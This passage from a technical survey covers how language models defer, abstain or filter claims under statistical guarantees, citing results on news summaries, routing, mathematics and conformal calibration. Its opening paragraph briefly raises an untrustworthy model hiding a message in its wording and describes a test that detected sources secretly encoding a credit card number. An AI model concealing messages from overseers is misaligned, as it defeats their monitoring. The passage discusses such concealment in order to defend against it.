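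But a guarantee about meanings doesn't cover the choice of words. An exact imitator should also reproduce the demonstrator's tone, and an untrustworthy model could hide a message in its wording. Kalai and colleagues tested their method on hidden messages in images, where one of three sources secretly encoded a credit card number. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Their method leaked nothing in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of them when allowed one attempt and in none when allowed four. The method compares the probabilities of exact outputs, and grouping outputs by meaning discards that information.

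### What happens with real language models

*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) compares the units directly. In one task, a small language model wrote news summaries of up to 20 tokens and could hand over to a larger one. In the other, a neural network planned a route through 50 cities and could hand over to an optimization program. The table shows how much each method improved the trade-off between errors and the number of tokens or cities handed over, compared with deferring at random.

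| What the system hands over | News summaries | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7.6% | not tested |
| Everything after a chosen point | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| The whole output | at most 0.35% | at most 6.2% |

The results favor finer units, but the measure leaves out the time spent switching, which would be a disadvantage of single tokens if a person supplied them. The 2.4% is also smaller than its standard deviation of 4 points across five runs. Like a human helper, the optimization program can complete a partial route but can't efficiently supply one city at a time. Rayan and Tewari prove that their training method approaches the best deferral rule as data accumulate, but they don't prove a limit on the error rate of any answer.

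A system can decide whether to defer at each token but still defer the whole answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a model abandon its answer at any token. A small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below the value of abstaining, the model stops and withholds the whole answer, so each answer is interrupted at most once, however many tokens the system checks.

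The next table shows accuracy on competition mathematics problems when the models answer only one problem in ten.

| When the model can abstain | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never (answers every problem) | 16% | 43% |
| Before it starts | 34% | 69% |
| After 100 tokens | 33% | 75% |
| At any token | 64% | 91% |

Davidov and colleagues prove that checking at every token is at least as good as deciding before the answer starts. They also prove that it is at least as good as checking once at a fixed later point, provided that answers that look bad early never recover by then. Both proofs assume that the system knows the exact chance of success. In practice it uses an estimate, so the accuracy figures have no formal guarantee.

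Systems that judge a whole task or answer are simpler but can be unreliable. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trains models to judge which tasks they can do and rewards them when eight judgments of the same task agree. After 30 rounds of training, accuracy on one test of this ability rose from 34% to 43% for a Llama model and from 39% to 48% for a Qwen model. A model can be consistently wrong and still earn the reward, a weakness shared by consistency checks on people. *Gatekeeper* (2025) passes uncertain answers to a larger model and finds that prompting the small model to express less confidence doesn't reliably help. Neither method limits the error rate.

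### Guarantees for claims and answers

Several methods use conformal calibration to give a statistical guarantee for long answers. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the basic procedure:

1. Split each answer into separate claims and give every claim a confidence score.
2. For each of n answers with known facts, record the highest score of any false claim.
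3. Sort these scores and choose a threshold high enough to cover a share of about 1 − α of them.
4. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below the threshold.

With 99 calibration answers and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th score in ascending order. With probability at least 90%, every claim that remains in a new answer is then true. The designer doesn't have to divide α among the claims, because the procedure calibrates on the worst false claim in each answer. But the new answers must come from the same distribution as the calibration answers, which may not hold if the imitator's own writing affects the next request.

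Deleting claims works better for biographies than for reasoning. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that removing a step from an argument can leave the next one unsupported. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples an answer whose claims all score well together, and abstains when it can't find one. These answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when claims depended on one another.

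The reported abstention rate also depends on the unit. *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies claim filtering to models that describe images, counts an answer as an abstention only if filtering removes every claim, so an answer cut from ten claims to one doesn't count. Its guarantee covers whole responses, while its accuracy figures for individual claims are only diagnostic.

A limit on errors can also be misleading if it counts abstentions as successes. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets them all wrong still satisfies a 5% limit on the chance of answering wrongly. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore aims for a guarantee on the chance that the model is correct when it answers.

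All these conformal guarantees assume random inputs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proves one for whole answers that holds even if an adversary reacts to the learner's past behavior. The learner chooses among 1,000 confidence thresholds and answers only if the model's confidence reaches the chosen one. When it answers, it learns whether the answer was right. If the confidence was 0.8, the learner can use that feedback to update every threshold up to 0.8, since each would have allowed the same answer.

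The error rate among answered questions approaches the target over many rounds, unless the learner ends up abstaining almost always. The proven limit on this error rate is loose. With 30,000 questions, a 5% target and half the questions answered, it allows an error rate of about 19% with 95% confidence. In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4, the learner's error rate after 15,000 questions was about 11%, close to the 10% target and well below what such a limit would allow. Without abstention, the error rate was 19%.

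Errors can be concentrated in the harder cases even when the average error rate is good. In mixed streams of questions with a 10% target, Lee and colleagues found error rates of 5% to 7% on the easier set and 16% to 21% on the harder one. An imitator with this kind of guarantee could copy a clerk's routine letters almost perfectly but make most of its mistakes on the difficult ones.
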